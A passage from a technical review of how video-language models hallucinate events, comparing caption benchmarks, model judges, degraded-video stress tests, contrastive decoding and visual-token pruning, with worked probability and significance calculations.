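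NOAH's relevance to token compression depends mainly on whether removing frames resembles removing tokens within frames. LLaVA-OneVision turns 8 frames into 1,568 visual tokens, a quarter of the 6,272 it uses for 32 frames. A pruning method could reach the same total by keeping 49 tokens in each of the 32 frames. With 8 frames, the model gets one complete picture every two seconds of the kitchen clip, so it may miss the one-second glance at the phone. Pruning keeps both frames that show the glance but may remove the patches that show the phone. NOAH therefore shows what happens when a model loses moments in time, but not whether it invents as much when it loses patches.

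### One caption, four scores

Other benchmarks also count invented and missing content, but they divide by different totals. *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds, each with a list of about 34 small events that people have checked. GPT-3.5 compares the caption with the list. The missing and hallucination rates are both divided by the number of events on the list, not the number in the caption. An invented event therefore raises the hallucination rate by the same amount in a long caption as in a short one, and a model can lower its rate by describing less.

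On the video-SALMONN 2 metric, VideoLLaMA 2, a 7B model that writes short captions, has a hallucination rate of 8.9% and a missing rate of 56.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about twice the hallucination rate, 17.4%, but it reports far more of what happens, with a missing rate of 21.9%. If hallucinated events were divided by the number of events in the captions, as in NOAH, both models would have a hallucination rate of about a fifth. A pruned model could therefore score better on the video-SALMONN 2 metric by writing shorter captions.

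*ARGUS* works with sentences. It has 500 videos with detailed human captions, and GPT-4o decides whether the human caption supports each sentence the model wrote. It also sorts the sentences into summaries, visual descriptions and actions. An unsupported sentence costs 1 point, and each pair of actions in the wrong order costs 0.1. The hallucination cost is then

100 × (total cost) / ((n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

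where n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported sentences that describe actions. The omission cost uses the same formula with the two captions swapped.

The denominator is meant as the highest possible cost, but it makes the score depend on what the true sentences are about. In the invented caption, all six sentences describe actions and three are true, so the hallucination cost is 100 × 3/3.3, or 91. If the three true sentences had described the kitchen instead, d would be 0 and the cost would be 50, with the same number of false statements. *ARGUS* gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a cost of 41, the best of 23 models, but that does not mean 41% of its sentences were false.

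*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference caption. Human annotators watch the video and mark each sentence of a model's caption as correct, incorrect or unknown, so a model is not penalised for a true detail that a reference caption might have left out. But a sentence can be marked incorrect for a wrong colour or position as well as for an invented action, and the benchmark does not measure omissions.

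For the invented caption, with one sentence per event in the human caption, the four sets of metrics give:

| Benchmark | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| NOAH | 3/6 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% of original events, 1/1 = 100% of inserted events |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |
| *ARGUS* | 3/3.3 = 91% | 2/2.3 = 87% |
| VidOmni-Bench | 3/6 = 50% | – |

*VidOmni-Bench* covers the most recent models and the widest range of video lengths, from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. On average, 24.1% of the sentences in a Gemini 3 Flash caption were incorrect. The figure was 26.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 39.5% for InternVL3.5-38B, 40.6% for Keye-VL 1.5 8B and 44.9% for video-SALMONN 2+ 72B. Keye-VL and video-SALMONN 2+ sometimes repeat a sentence after the video has moved on, and the annotators mark each repetition as incorrect, which raises their rates. For every model, at least 85% of the captions had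 one or more incorrect sentences.

The choice of metric matters for pruning because hallucinations can fall while omissions rise. Kim and colleagues kept 10% of the visual tokens in a test on ARGUS. With FastVID, the hallucination cost fell from 55.08 to 51.54 while the omission cost rose from 73.30 to 79.01. With VisionZip, the hallucination cost rose slightly, to 56.19, and the omission cost rose to 80.57. Pruning therefore made the captions less complete without a large or consistent change in hallucination, whereas removing frames in NOAH made both rates worse. Part of FastVID's apparent gain could come from the ARGUS formula, since a model that describes more scenery and fewer actions can get a lower hallucination cost without making fewer false statements.

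A good score on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) reports that EVA, a system that answers questions about videos, did best on two tests of finding and understanding content in videos but poorly on ELV-Halluc and VideoHallucer's hallucination questions.

### How far to trust a model judge

NOAH's two judges rank models in largely the same order, with correlations above 0.95 between their scores on most metrics, but they give different error rates. For the same LLaVA-OneVision captions, EHR is 0.278 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.199 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. That gap of 0.079 is larger than the 0.054 the model gained by going from 8 to 32 frames. A judge that is always too strict does little harm when researchers compare one model before and after pruning, unless they change judges between the two tests or the judge's mistakes depend on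 how long and detailed the captions are.

The choice of judge can even change the ranking of models with close scores. With GPT-4o as judge, 44.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions contain an invention, compared with 49.4% of GPT-4o's. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, 47.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions and 41.4% of GPT-4o's do, so neither judge favours its own model family here.

*ARGUS* had 26 graduate students watch clips and review GPT-4o's verdict on each line of a caption. On average, they agreed with 91% of the verdicts in a clip. Nearly all the disagreements were about lines that GPT-4o had called hallucinations but the students considered true, mostly because they described visual details missing from the human caption. These errors affected about 8% of lines. If GPT-4o had called half of all lines hallucinations, about one in six of those verdicts would be wrong.

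The same weakness may affect more of the score than this. About two thirds of the hallucinations counted in ARGUS are statements that the human caption neither supports nor contradicts, and this share grows as models improve. Some of these statements are invented, and others are true details missing from the caption. NOAH's answer key is likely to miss more true details than that of ARGUS, since NOAH's captions average 48 words and those of ARGUS average 478, according to *VidOmni-Bench*.

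A judge that watches the video could in principle avoid this problem, but current models are poor judges. Kim, Chang and colleagues asked models to find the incorrect sentences in their benchmark's captions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 39.9% of them, and 54.7% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures and is computed for each caption before averaging, was 41.7. Flagging every sentence might score higher. About 35% of the sentences in a typical caption are incorrect, and flagging every sentence in such a caption gives an F1 of 52, although the average over real captions would be somewhat lower.

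Models also overlook errors in their own captions. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 40 on captions by other models but only 21.9 on its own. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 5.3 on its own captions, and 26.2 when sentences flagged by InternVL3.5-38B also counted. Sampling more frames, between 1 and 10 per second, did not consistently improve Qwen3-VL-32B's judgements. The human annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers settled the disputed cases themselves.

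*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) introduces VidHalLoc, a benchmark for testing hallucination detectors. It has 2,000 instances from 1,090 videos, each with a question, a true answer and a false answer that differs in one detail. The instances are divided equally among eight types of error. Five types concern things and scenes, such as whether an object is present or how many there are, and the other three concern actions, the order of events and camera movement. AI agents wrote the answers and checked them against the video, and people then audited 800 instances. The two reviewers chose the same type of error 96.6% of the time.

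The judge receives one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it. As in VideoHallucer, it gets credit only if it judges both answers correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The scores below are percentages on a subset of 800 instances.

| System | Accepts true answer | Rejects false answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 66.63 | 37.13 | 6.50 |
| PAC-S | 47.75 | 56.88 | 7.25 |
| Owl-Con | 67.50 | 59.25 | 33.13 |
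| FIFA | 44.25 | 88.88 | 34.63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 72.38 | 25.63 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.88 | 83.38 | 73.00 |
| GPT-5 | 83.63 | 92.75 | 79.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.50 | 84.50 | 81.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.25 | 84.63 | 83.63 |

The first four are dedicated hallucination detectors. EMScore and PAC-S convert the text and frames to vectors and measure how closely they match. Changing one detail barely changes the match, so these two tend to accept both answers or reject both, and they score well below chance as a result. Owl-Con is a video model trained to decide whether a video supports a statement. FIFA splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one. It rejects both answers in 54% of the instances, so a hallucination rate based on its results would be much too high.

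Part of the trouble is that each detector uses the same cut-off between accepting and rejecting for every video and every type of error. FIFA gives the true answer the higher score in about 75% of instances, with ties counted as half. Such a detector could still be useful for comparing two captions of the same video, even if it is unreliable at accepting or rejecting a single caption.

Errors about events are the hardest to catch. On the order of events, PAC-S got none of the 100 instances right, EMScore got 1, Owl-Con 12 and FIFA 21. FIFA was also the best of the four on actions, with 31. General video models do much better overall, but even Gemini 3 Flash got only 55.8% of the action instances in the captioning task right. In one video, people ride horses through shallow water, but in the false answer they lead the horses. GPT-5 and FIFA judged both the true and false answers correctly,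 while Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B accepted the false answer along with the true one.

These scores do not apply directly to the judges in NOAH and ARGUS, which compare two texts and do not have to recognise actions on screen. VidHalLoc's false answers are also harder to detect than many real errors, because only one detail is false. A judge has more to notice in a caption in which the man fries eggs on an unlit stove.

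## Blank and degraded videos: what a model says when it sees little

When researchers remove frames, the model loses whole moments. They can also keep the video's length but degrade the picture, by turning every frame black or adding noise or blur. These tests show how much an answer depends on the video, and what the model relies on when the video shows little.

### How evidence competes with expectation

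Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of this competition. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, write the probability of the next word as proportional to the product of two factors. One is the language prior, here the word's probability given the text alone. The other is a visual likelihood, which is how probable the image would be if the word were correct. For a claim that is either true or false, the rule is easiest to use with odds:

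P(riding | video) / P(not riding | video) = P(riding) / P(not riding) × P(video | riding) / P(video | not riding)

The odds after seeing the video, on the left, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the video favours one claim over the other.

Suppose a video shows a person standing beside a bicycle, and the model's prior odds for "riding" are 4 to 1 because most people with bicycles in its training data were riding them. With no video, the probability of "riding" would be 0.80. With every detail present, the video is 20 times as probable if the person is not riding, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 20. The odds are then 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, a probability of 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If the video loses detail and the ratio weakens to 1 to 2, the odds become 2 and the probability 0.67. The video is still evidence against riding, but it is too weak to outweigh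 the prior.

"Riding" becomes the likelier answer once the ratio is weaker than 1 to 4. The evidence could weaken from a ratio of 1 to 20 to one of 1 to 5, raising the probability of "riding" from 0.17 to 0.44, and a yes/no test would show no change. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for image models, which often kept the same answer after losing the relevant part of the picture, although the gap between their "yes" and "no" scores shrank. The person reading the answer doesn't see these scores. If the software always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding), a probability of 0.67 produces the same answer as one of 0.99.

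The rule is an idealisation. Jiang and colleagues use it to interpret a model's behaviour, but say that separating the model's internal features into the two factors is intractable. Training does not guarantee that a model treats a damaged video as weak evidence, and unfamiliar input could push the answer in either direction.

### Answers to a black screen

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) showed six models ten seconds of black frames and asked which cooking action came first or last. One of the four options was that the video did not allow an answer. People chose it every time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 15.6% of the time, the 72B version 14.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.3%, all below the 25% expected from random guessing. Only GPT-5-nano did better, at 56.8%.

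In 70% to 74% of its wrong answers, each model chose the action that comes first or last in the usual recipe. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, that share would have been a third. The models were therefore relying on the usual order of steps when the video was empty. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Some models don't abstain even when given the option. When Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time under heavy noise, but only 5% of the time when three quarters of the image was blacked out, and never when there was no image. Visible damage seems to prompt this model to abstain more than missing content does.

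Another REVEAL test comes closer to measuring event hallucination. Sethuraman and colleagues cut one meaningful action out of each of 100 first-person videos, joined the remaining parts, and asked models for a one-sentence description of only what was visible. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge and rejected any description with content beyond a reference summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 38% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 25% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 18%, compared with 78% for people. These figures don't measure how often models invented the missing action, because the judge also rejected inferred motives and true details that the summary left out. Running the same test on the uncut videos would have shown how many of the failures came from the cut.

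The prompt can also suggest that an event occurred. Sethuraman and colleagues gave models a false description of an event in the video, said that someone had observed it after carefully studying the video, and asked whether the models agreed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the claim 29.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9%. The test had no matching set of true claims, so it cannot separate deference to the user from a general habit of agreeing.

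### Attention and KL divergence as tests of grounding

An answer is grounded if it depends on what the video shows. To look for grounding inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sethuraman and colleagues combined real, blank and noise videos with two kinds of prompt. The neutral prompt asked what was happening. The biased prompt asked for the last action and listed four steps of cooking an omelette in their usual order, ending with "serve".

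When the model produced the first token of its answer about a real video, it gave the video tokens 24.6% of its attention under the neutral prompt and 11.8% under the biased one. In the layer where the video received the most attention, the share fell from 70.6% to 35.2%. With a blank video, the share was at most 5%.

They then compared the model's outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

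KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

Here P is the distribution over possible next tokens w with the real video, and Q is the distribution with the blank or noise video. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. In the bicycle example, P gives probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83 and Q gives 0.67 and 0.33, so the divergence is 0.53 with natural logarithms.

| Comparison | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt |
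|---|---|---|
| Real against blank video | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Real against noise video | 1.98 | 0.10 |

Under the neutral prompt, the model described the real video and correctly reported that the blank one showed nothing, so the video clearly affected its answers. Under the biased prompt, it gave the same answers for both, and Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the video had become "causally inert". How strongly a model's answers are grounded in the video can therefore depend on the question.

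The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The neutral question is open-ended, but the biased one is multiple-choice, so its first token is mostly limited to four letters whatever the video shows. If the model spread its probability evenly over those letters for a blank video, the divergence could not exceed log 4, or about 1.39, even if the real video made the model certain of one letter. A small divergence can also reverse the answer, as when the probability of one of two options shifts from 60% to 38%, a divergence of only about 0.10. And if the real video does end with serving, a model will answer "serve" whether it watches the video or guesses from the recipe. A fairer comparison would use the same four options in both questions and change only how strongly the wording suggests one of them.

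Sethuraman and colleagues also tried prompts of intermediate strength. Attention to the video fell steadily, from 24.6% to 21.6%, 20.1% and 11.8%. The divergence between real and blank video fell from 4.27 to 2.06, rose to 2.24, then fell to 0.48, although they describe both measures as falling steadily.

Even so, KL divergence is better evidence of grounding than attention, because it measures how the output changes when the video is changed. Attention shows only where a layer takes its input from. Later layers may not use that input, and some of the attention may go to attention sinks. Low attention doesn't prove that the model isn't using the video either, since earlier layers may already have copied what matters into the text tokens. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about falling attention in deeper layers. Attention shares also sum to one, so a longer prompt leaves less for the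 video, and the biased prompt is much longer. Sethuraman and colleagues call their attention results correlational and suggest blocking attention to the video as a stricter test.

A further experiment shows that evidence can be present in the tokens and still not reach the answer. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The classifiers were right 73.1% of the time using the vision encoder's output. Using the language model's vectors, they were right 67.9% of the time at layer 9 but only 51.4% at layer 18, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the direction of camera movement, which had four options, accuracy was only 39.3% even with the encoder's output. A selector would not fix either problem, even if it kept every relevant token. However, the classifiers in the language model used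 only the last visual token, so they could have missed information that had moved elsewhere.

### INFACT: the same question about a clean and a damaged video

Black frames remove everything. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, test milder damage, on 9,800 questions and 14 models that each receive 16 frames. Every model answers the same question about a clean video and a damaged copy. The resist rate is then

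RR = (questions answered correctly on both copies) / (questions answered correctly on the clean copy)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on clean videos, and 48 of those 60 are still correct after blurring, its resist rate is 80%. The rate excludes the 40 questions the model got wrong on clean videos, so questions it could never answer don't hide the effect of the blurring.

The noise simulates a poor sensor or low light, and the blur simulates a shaking camera. Yang and colleagues made the low-bitrate copies by re-encoding the files at about 15% of their original bitrate, which leaves the number of visual tokens unchanged. They also overlaid subtitles, a fifth of them misleading and the rest irrelevant. The figures below are percentages for questions that can be answered from the video itself.

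| Model | Clean accuracy | RR, noise | RR, blur | RR, low bitrate | RR, added subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.1 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 78.5 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 71.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.6 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 94.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4 | 85.9 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

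Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost more than a third of its correct answers when the videos were blurred. People who viewed samples of 200 videos for each kind of damage found at least 99.5% of the questions about noisy, blurred and low-bitrate videos still answerable, and they nearly always gave the original answer. The videos therefore still contained the evidence needed to answer, but it was too weak for the model.

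The low-bitrate figures may be unreliable because they are identical, to the third decimal place for all 14 models, to those reported separately for questions that require outside knowledge. They may be pooled over both sets of questions, or someone may have copied them by mistake.

Averaged over the 14 models, the resist rate is 81% for noise, 78% for blur and 70% for added subtitles. Text that competes with the video did more harm than a degraded picture, much as the biased prompt did in REVEAL. Across the same models, accuracy on clean videos correlates with stability at 0.978, although the abstract of *INFACT* warns that such accuracy does not reliably translate into stability.

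A low resist rate does not necessarily mean more hallucination. Many of the questions concern colours, counts or on-screen text, and Yang and colleagues don't report whether the new wrong answers were the ones a language prior would make more likely. The measure also leaves out answers that go from wrong to right. Some of the correct answers on clean videos were lucky guesses, which slight damage to the video could change. Models given the question without any video scored between 26% and 31%.

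Yang and colleagues also shuffled or reversed the frames for questions that depend on their order, so that the original answer was no longer correct. On questions about whether a procedure was in the right order, eight open models never changed an answer that had been correct. They may have failed to detect the order, but a model that gives the same answer to every such question would also produce this result. On the questions answerable from the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 24% of its correct answers and Gemini 3 Flash changed 54%.

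### Contrastive decoding: weakening the video on purpose

If a weakened video reveals what a model expects, researchers can try to use it to correct the answer. In contrastive decoding, the model processes the input twice, once intact and once weakened, and the software subtracts part of the second result from the first. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to video as temporal contrastive decoding, in which the weakened copy has fewer frames:

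z_t = (1 + α) · logit(y_t | V, x, y_<t) − α · logit(y_t | S(V), x, y_<t)

A logit is a token's score before the scores become probabilities. V is the original video, S(V) the copy with fewer frames, and α the strength of the correction. The correction raises the scores of tokens that depend on the extra frames and doesn't change the scores of tokens that do equally well without them.

The usual description is that the method subtracts the prior. In the odds picture, it works slightly differently. The prior contributes to both passes, with weights of 1 + α and −α, so it remains in the result with a weight of exactly 1. What the method amplifies is the evidence that the weakened copy lost:

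corrected odds = prior odds × LR_full × (LR_full / LR_weak)^α

LR_full and LR_weak are the likelihood ratios for the two copies. Suppose the prior odds for "riding" are 4 to 1 again, but the full video gives only weak evidence against it, with LR_full = 1/3. The odds are then 4/3, and the model wrongly outputs "riding". If the weakened copy gives no evidence either way, LR_weak is 1. With α = 1, the corrected odds are 4/9, a probability of 0.31, so the model now gives the right answer. But if the weakened copy gave stronger evidence against riding than the full one, say LR_weak = 1/6, the correction would raise the probability of "riding" from 0.57 to 0.73.

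Zhang and colleagues tested the method on EventHallusion's yes/no questions, using greedy decoding both with and without the correction. The scores below are percentages before and after the correction.

| Model | Frames, full and weakened | Entire | Mix | Misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 32 and 8 | 49.12 → 50.88 | 70.47 → 73.58 | 71.57 → 74.51 | 64.79 → 67.48 |
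| VideoChat2 | 16 and 4 | 16.67 → 17.54 | 47.67 → 49.74 | 22.55 → 25.49 | 32.76 → 34.72 |
| VILA | 12 and 8 | 53.51 → 50.88 | 58.55 → 66.32 | 83.33 → 84.31 | 63.33 → 66.50 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video got 11 more answers right out of 409. VILA got 15 more right in the Mix group and one more in the Misleading group, but three fewer in the Entire group. Since "yes" is often correct in Mix and almost never in Entire, a small shift towards "yes" might explain part of VILA's result, though not its extra correct answer in Misleading.

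How much the copy is weakened also matters. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, copies of 4 and 8 frames both scored 67.48% overall, and 16 frames scored 66.75%. A single frame scored 64.30%, slightly worse than no correction. With only one frame, the contrast may reflect general damage to the input more than the loss of movement.

Studies of image models cast doubt on the gains from contrastive decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes them largely to a push towards "yes" and to a filter that removes improbable tokens, which makes random sampling behave much like greedy decoding. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested visual contrastive decoding, which uses a noisy copy of the image as its contrast. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes", the method pushed the answer further towards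 "yes" in 96.5% of cases. Shifting the balance between "yes" and "no" by the same amount on every question, whatever the image, raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. In image captions, greedy decoding produced fewer invented objects than contrastive decoding with sampling.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so a change in sampling cannot explain their gains. A shift in the balance between "yes" and "no" answers could still explain the gains, and they did not compare their method with a fixed shift.

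Contrastive methods also differ in their effect on accuracy. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B five named objects and asked it to choose the one in the image, which removes any advantage from saying "yes". Noise-based contrast favoured the true object in only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), which weakens the input by keeping only the least important visual tokens, raised accuracy to 81.5%. AvisC, which also alters the visual tokens, raised it to 83.1%. Bendre and colleagues found that SID pushed both true and false answers towards "yes", but the true ones further. The two results are compatible, because a push that is the same for every object cancels out when the model chooses between them. Neither group tested temporal contrastive decoding.

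In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that removing the image changed an image model's next-token distribution less as the model wrote more. The model relies partly on the text it has already written in place of the image, whether or not that text is true. The contrast therefore weakens late in a description, where invented details are more common. Zhang and colleagues reported gains only for yes/no questions, so their results leave open whether the method reduces invented events in captions.

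### Why damage to the whole picture is a poor stand-in for pruning

Noise, blur and black frames affect the whole picture, while the effect of pruning depends on which tokens the selector keeps. In the kitchen clip, blur would make both the phone and the tiles harder to recognise, but pruning might keep the tiles in full detail and remove every token that shows the phone.

Selective token removal could be worse than having no video. Suppose a selector keeps the bicycle and the person's upper body but drops the feet on the ground. The remaining tokens may favor riding over standing by a likelihood ratio of, say, 2 to 1. The prior odds of 4 to 1 then become 8 to 1, which raises the probability of riding from 0.80 without video to 0.89. If the selector instead dropped tokens that misleadingly suggested riding, the model would become more likely to answer correctly. Tests that degrade the video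 uniformly provide little evidence about either case.

Damaged frames also look damaged. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could report that a black video showed nothing, but pruning leaves no such clue.

The share of tokens removed is also a poor guide to how much visual information is lost. When Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object was present fell by only about 3%. The remaining tokens still covered much of the scene, and the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches. Bendre and colleagues found that even in SID's weakened pass, which keeps only the least informative tokens, a simple classifier ranked a present object above an absent one about 80% of the time. Objects that fill many patches can survive this kind of loss, but the glance at the phone has only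 eight tokens and is much easier to lose.

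## Removing 80 to 90 percent of the tokens: event tests against multiple-choice tests

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues directly tested how pruning affects a model's account of events. They applied four existing pruning methods to LLaVA-OneVision-7B and to LLaVA-Video-7B, a related model trained on synthetic video instructions. Each model received 32 frames, and the pruning methods kept 20%, 15% or 10% of the visual tokens. They evaluated the pruned models on EventHallusion, with GPT-5 judging the descriptions, and on several multiple-choice tests, including MVBench. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. A dash means the paper gives no result.

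| Kept | Method | LLaVA-OneVision: yes/no | LLaVA-OneVision: descriptions | LLaVA-OneVision: MVBench | LLaVA-Video: yes/no | LLaVA-Video: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 63.33 | 38.74 | 58.54 | 69.68 | 44.37 |
| 20% | PruneVid | 60.04 | 32.45 | – | – | – |
| | HoliTom | 63.57 | 35.76 | – | – | – |
| | FastVID | 55.99 | 37.09 | – | – | – |
| | VisionZip | 58.44 | 35.76 | – | – | – |
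| 15% | PruneVid | 58.44 | 35.10 | 57.26 | 62.59 | 33.11 |
| | HoliTom | 63.08 | 36.42 | 57.63 | 67.97 | 44.37 |
| | FastVID | 52.57 | 30.46 | 57.55 | 59.17 | 35.76 |
| | VisionZip | 58.44 | 34.44 | 56.42 | 59.41 | 30.13 |
| 10% | PruneVid | 56.72 | 32.12 | 56.74 | 57.96 | 31.46 |
| | HoliTom | 60.88 | 36.75 | 57.11 | 65.77 | 40.40 |
| | FastVID | 49.63 | 31.46 | 56.42 | 55.35 | 35.10 |
| | VisionZip | 50.37 | 28.15 | 54.16 | 44.99 | 21.85 |

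At 10% retention, VisionZip cost LLaVA-OneVision about 13 points on the yes/no questions but only 4 on MVBench. As shares of the unpruned scores, the losses at 10% are:

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision: yes/no | LLaVA-OneVision: descriptions | LLaVA-OneVision: MVBench | LLaVA-Video: yes/no | LLaVA-Video: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PruneVid | 10.4% | 17.1% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 29.1% |
| HoliTom | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
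| FastVID | 21.6% | 18.8% | 3.6% | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| VisionZip | 20.5% | 27.3% | 7.5% | 35.4% | 50.8% |

Without compression, LLaVA-Video has better event scores than LLaVA-OneVision, but with VisionZip it scores lower and loses half of its accepted descriptions. Both models lose far less with HoliTom than with the other methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to attention sinks, which HoliTom's temporal step tends to remove.

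### Which differences are solid

EventHallusion is small, so these percentages correspond to modest numbers of answers. With VisionZip keeping 10% of the tokens, LLaVA-OneVision's correct answers fell from 259 to 206 out of 409, and its accepted descriptions fell from 117 to 85 out of 302. LLaVA-Video's correct answers fell from 285 to 184, and its accepted descriptions fell from 134 to 66.

If the two yes/no scores for LLaVA-OneVision came from separate sets of 409 questions, the standard error of their difference would be 3.4 points, and a drop of more than 6.7 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the model answered the same questions both times, so only the questions whose result changed matter. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

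z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant. Here b − c is 53. The paper does not give b + c, but it can be at most 353, which would require the pruned model to fail on 203 questions the full model got right and succeed on all 150 it got wrong. Even then, z would be 2.8. The same worst case gives 2.3 for LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions, and 5.4 and 4.8 for LLaVA-Video's two scores. VisionZip's losses are therefore real, whichever answers changed.

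HoliTom's losses are uncertain. With HoliTom, LLaVA-OneVision gave 10 fewer correct yes/no answers, which would be significant only if at most 26 answers in total had switched between right and wrong. More than 26 probably switched, since nine tenths of the tokens were removed. LLaVA-Video gave 16 fewer correct answers, so a small real loss is plausible, but either result could be noise. The number of accepted descriptions from LLaVA-OneVision rose as HoliTom kept fewer tokens, from 108 at 20% retention to 110 at 15% and 111 at 10%, but these differences are too small to interpret.

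HoliTom's lead over VisionZip at 10% is more secure, with 43 more correct yes/no answers on LLaVA-OneVision (z of at least 2.2). FastVID and VisionZip differ by only three answers, too few to rank them.

These calculations account only for chance variation in which questions the benchmark includes. They leave out GPT-5's errors as a judge, and they treat all questions as independent although a few share a video. With this many methods and settings, some differences will have a z above 1.96 by chance, and this is a greater concern for a z of 2.3 than for a z of 5.

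### Why multiple-choice scores fall less

Kim and colleagues suggest that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the language prior and a rough impression of the video. Two papers support this by testing models without video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks with strong closed models. On MVBench, where random guessing earns 28.7%, it reports 46.0% with no video, 53.7% with a single frame and 67.7% with 32 frames. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) found that, averaged over six benchmarks, Gemini 3.6 Flash without video kept 51% of its accuracy and 29% of its margin over random guessing. Black frames gave nearly the same scores as no video.

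Some models score higher without the video than others do with it. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that on VideoMME, another multiple-choice test, the language model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0% when given only the text, while Video-LLaVA scored 39.9% with the video.

The options also help a model that has seen only part of what it needs. Suppose the question is what the man in the kitchen clip does after setting down the eggs, and the options are that he looks at his phone, washes the pan, feeds a cat or opens a window. If pruning removed the tokens that showed the phone, the model may still see that the pan stays on the stove and that there is no cat or window, and so choose the phone by elimination. If it were asked to describe the clip instead, it would have no reason to mention a phone.

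Piercy and colleagues showed how much this can matter by having AI agents search videos without seeing the answer options, then revealing the options at the final step. Accuracy was within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, the agent Gaia scored 79.2% this way. When it had to write its own answers after the same kind of search, one model judge accepted 58.7% of them and another accepted 53.3%. Some of that gap reflects the judges' strictness, but in both cases the agent gathered its evidence without seeing the options.

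Scores fell further on the yes/no questions than on MVBench, and random guessing can't explain the difference. Guessing earns 50% on a yes/no question and 25% on a question with four options, so it raises the yes/no score more. When VisionZip kept 10% of the tokens, LLaVA-OneVision lost 15% of its margin over guessing on MVBench and 97% on EventHallusion's yes/no questions.

A better explanation is that the language prior helps on MVBench and hurts on EventHallusion. On MVBench, a model given only the text scores about 17 points above chance, so a model that loses visual evidence can often answer correctly by choosing what usually happens. On many EventHallusion questions, that choice is wrong. Part of the gap between the tests therefore comes from how often the expected answer is correct, not just from how much visual detail the questions require.

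Other results from Kim and colleagues also fit poorly with a simple division between coarse multiple-choice tests and detailed event tests. On VideoMME's short videos (up to two minutes), keeping 10% of the tokens with VisionZip lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 71.22% to 61.00%, a relative loss of 14%. On the two video sets in VideoComp, which tests whether models notice subtle changes in actions and objects, VisionZip's relative losses were 7% and 9%, about the same as on MVBench. FastVID's relative loss was 18% on both sets, although it did better than VisionZip on MVBench.

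The multiple-choice average is also a poor guide to which method will preserve events. At 10% retention, PruneVid and HoliTom lowered the average on Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests by almost the same amount, 3.17% and 3.21%. But LLaVA-OneVision got 17 fewer yes/no answers and 14 fewer descriptions right with PruneVid than with HoliTom, and LLaVA-Video got 32 and 27 fewer.

### SimpleComp and the 1% result

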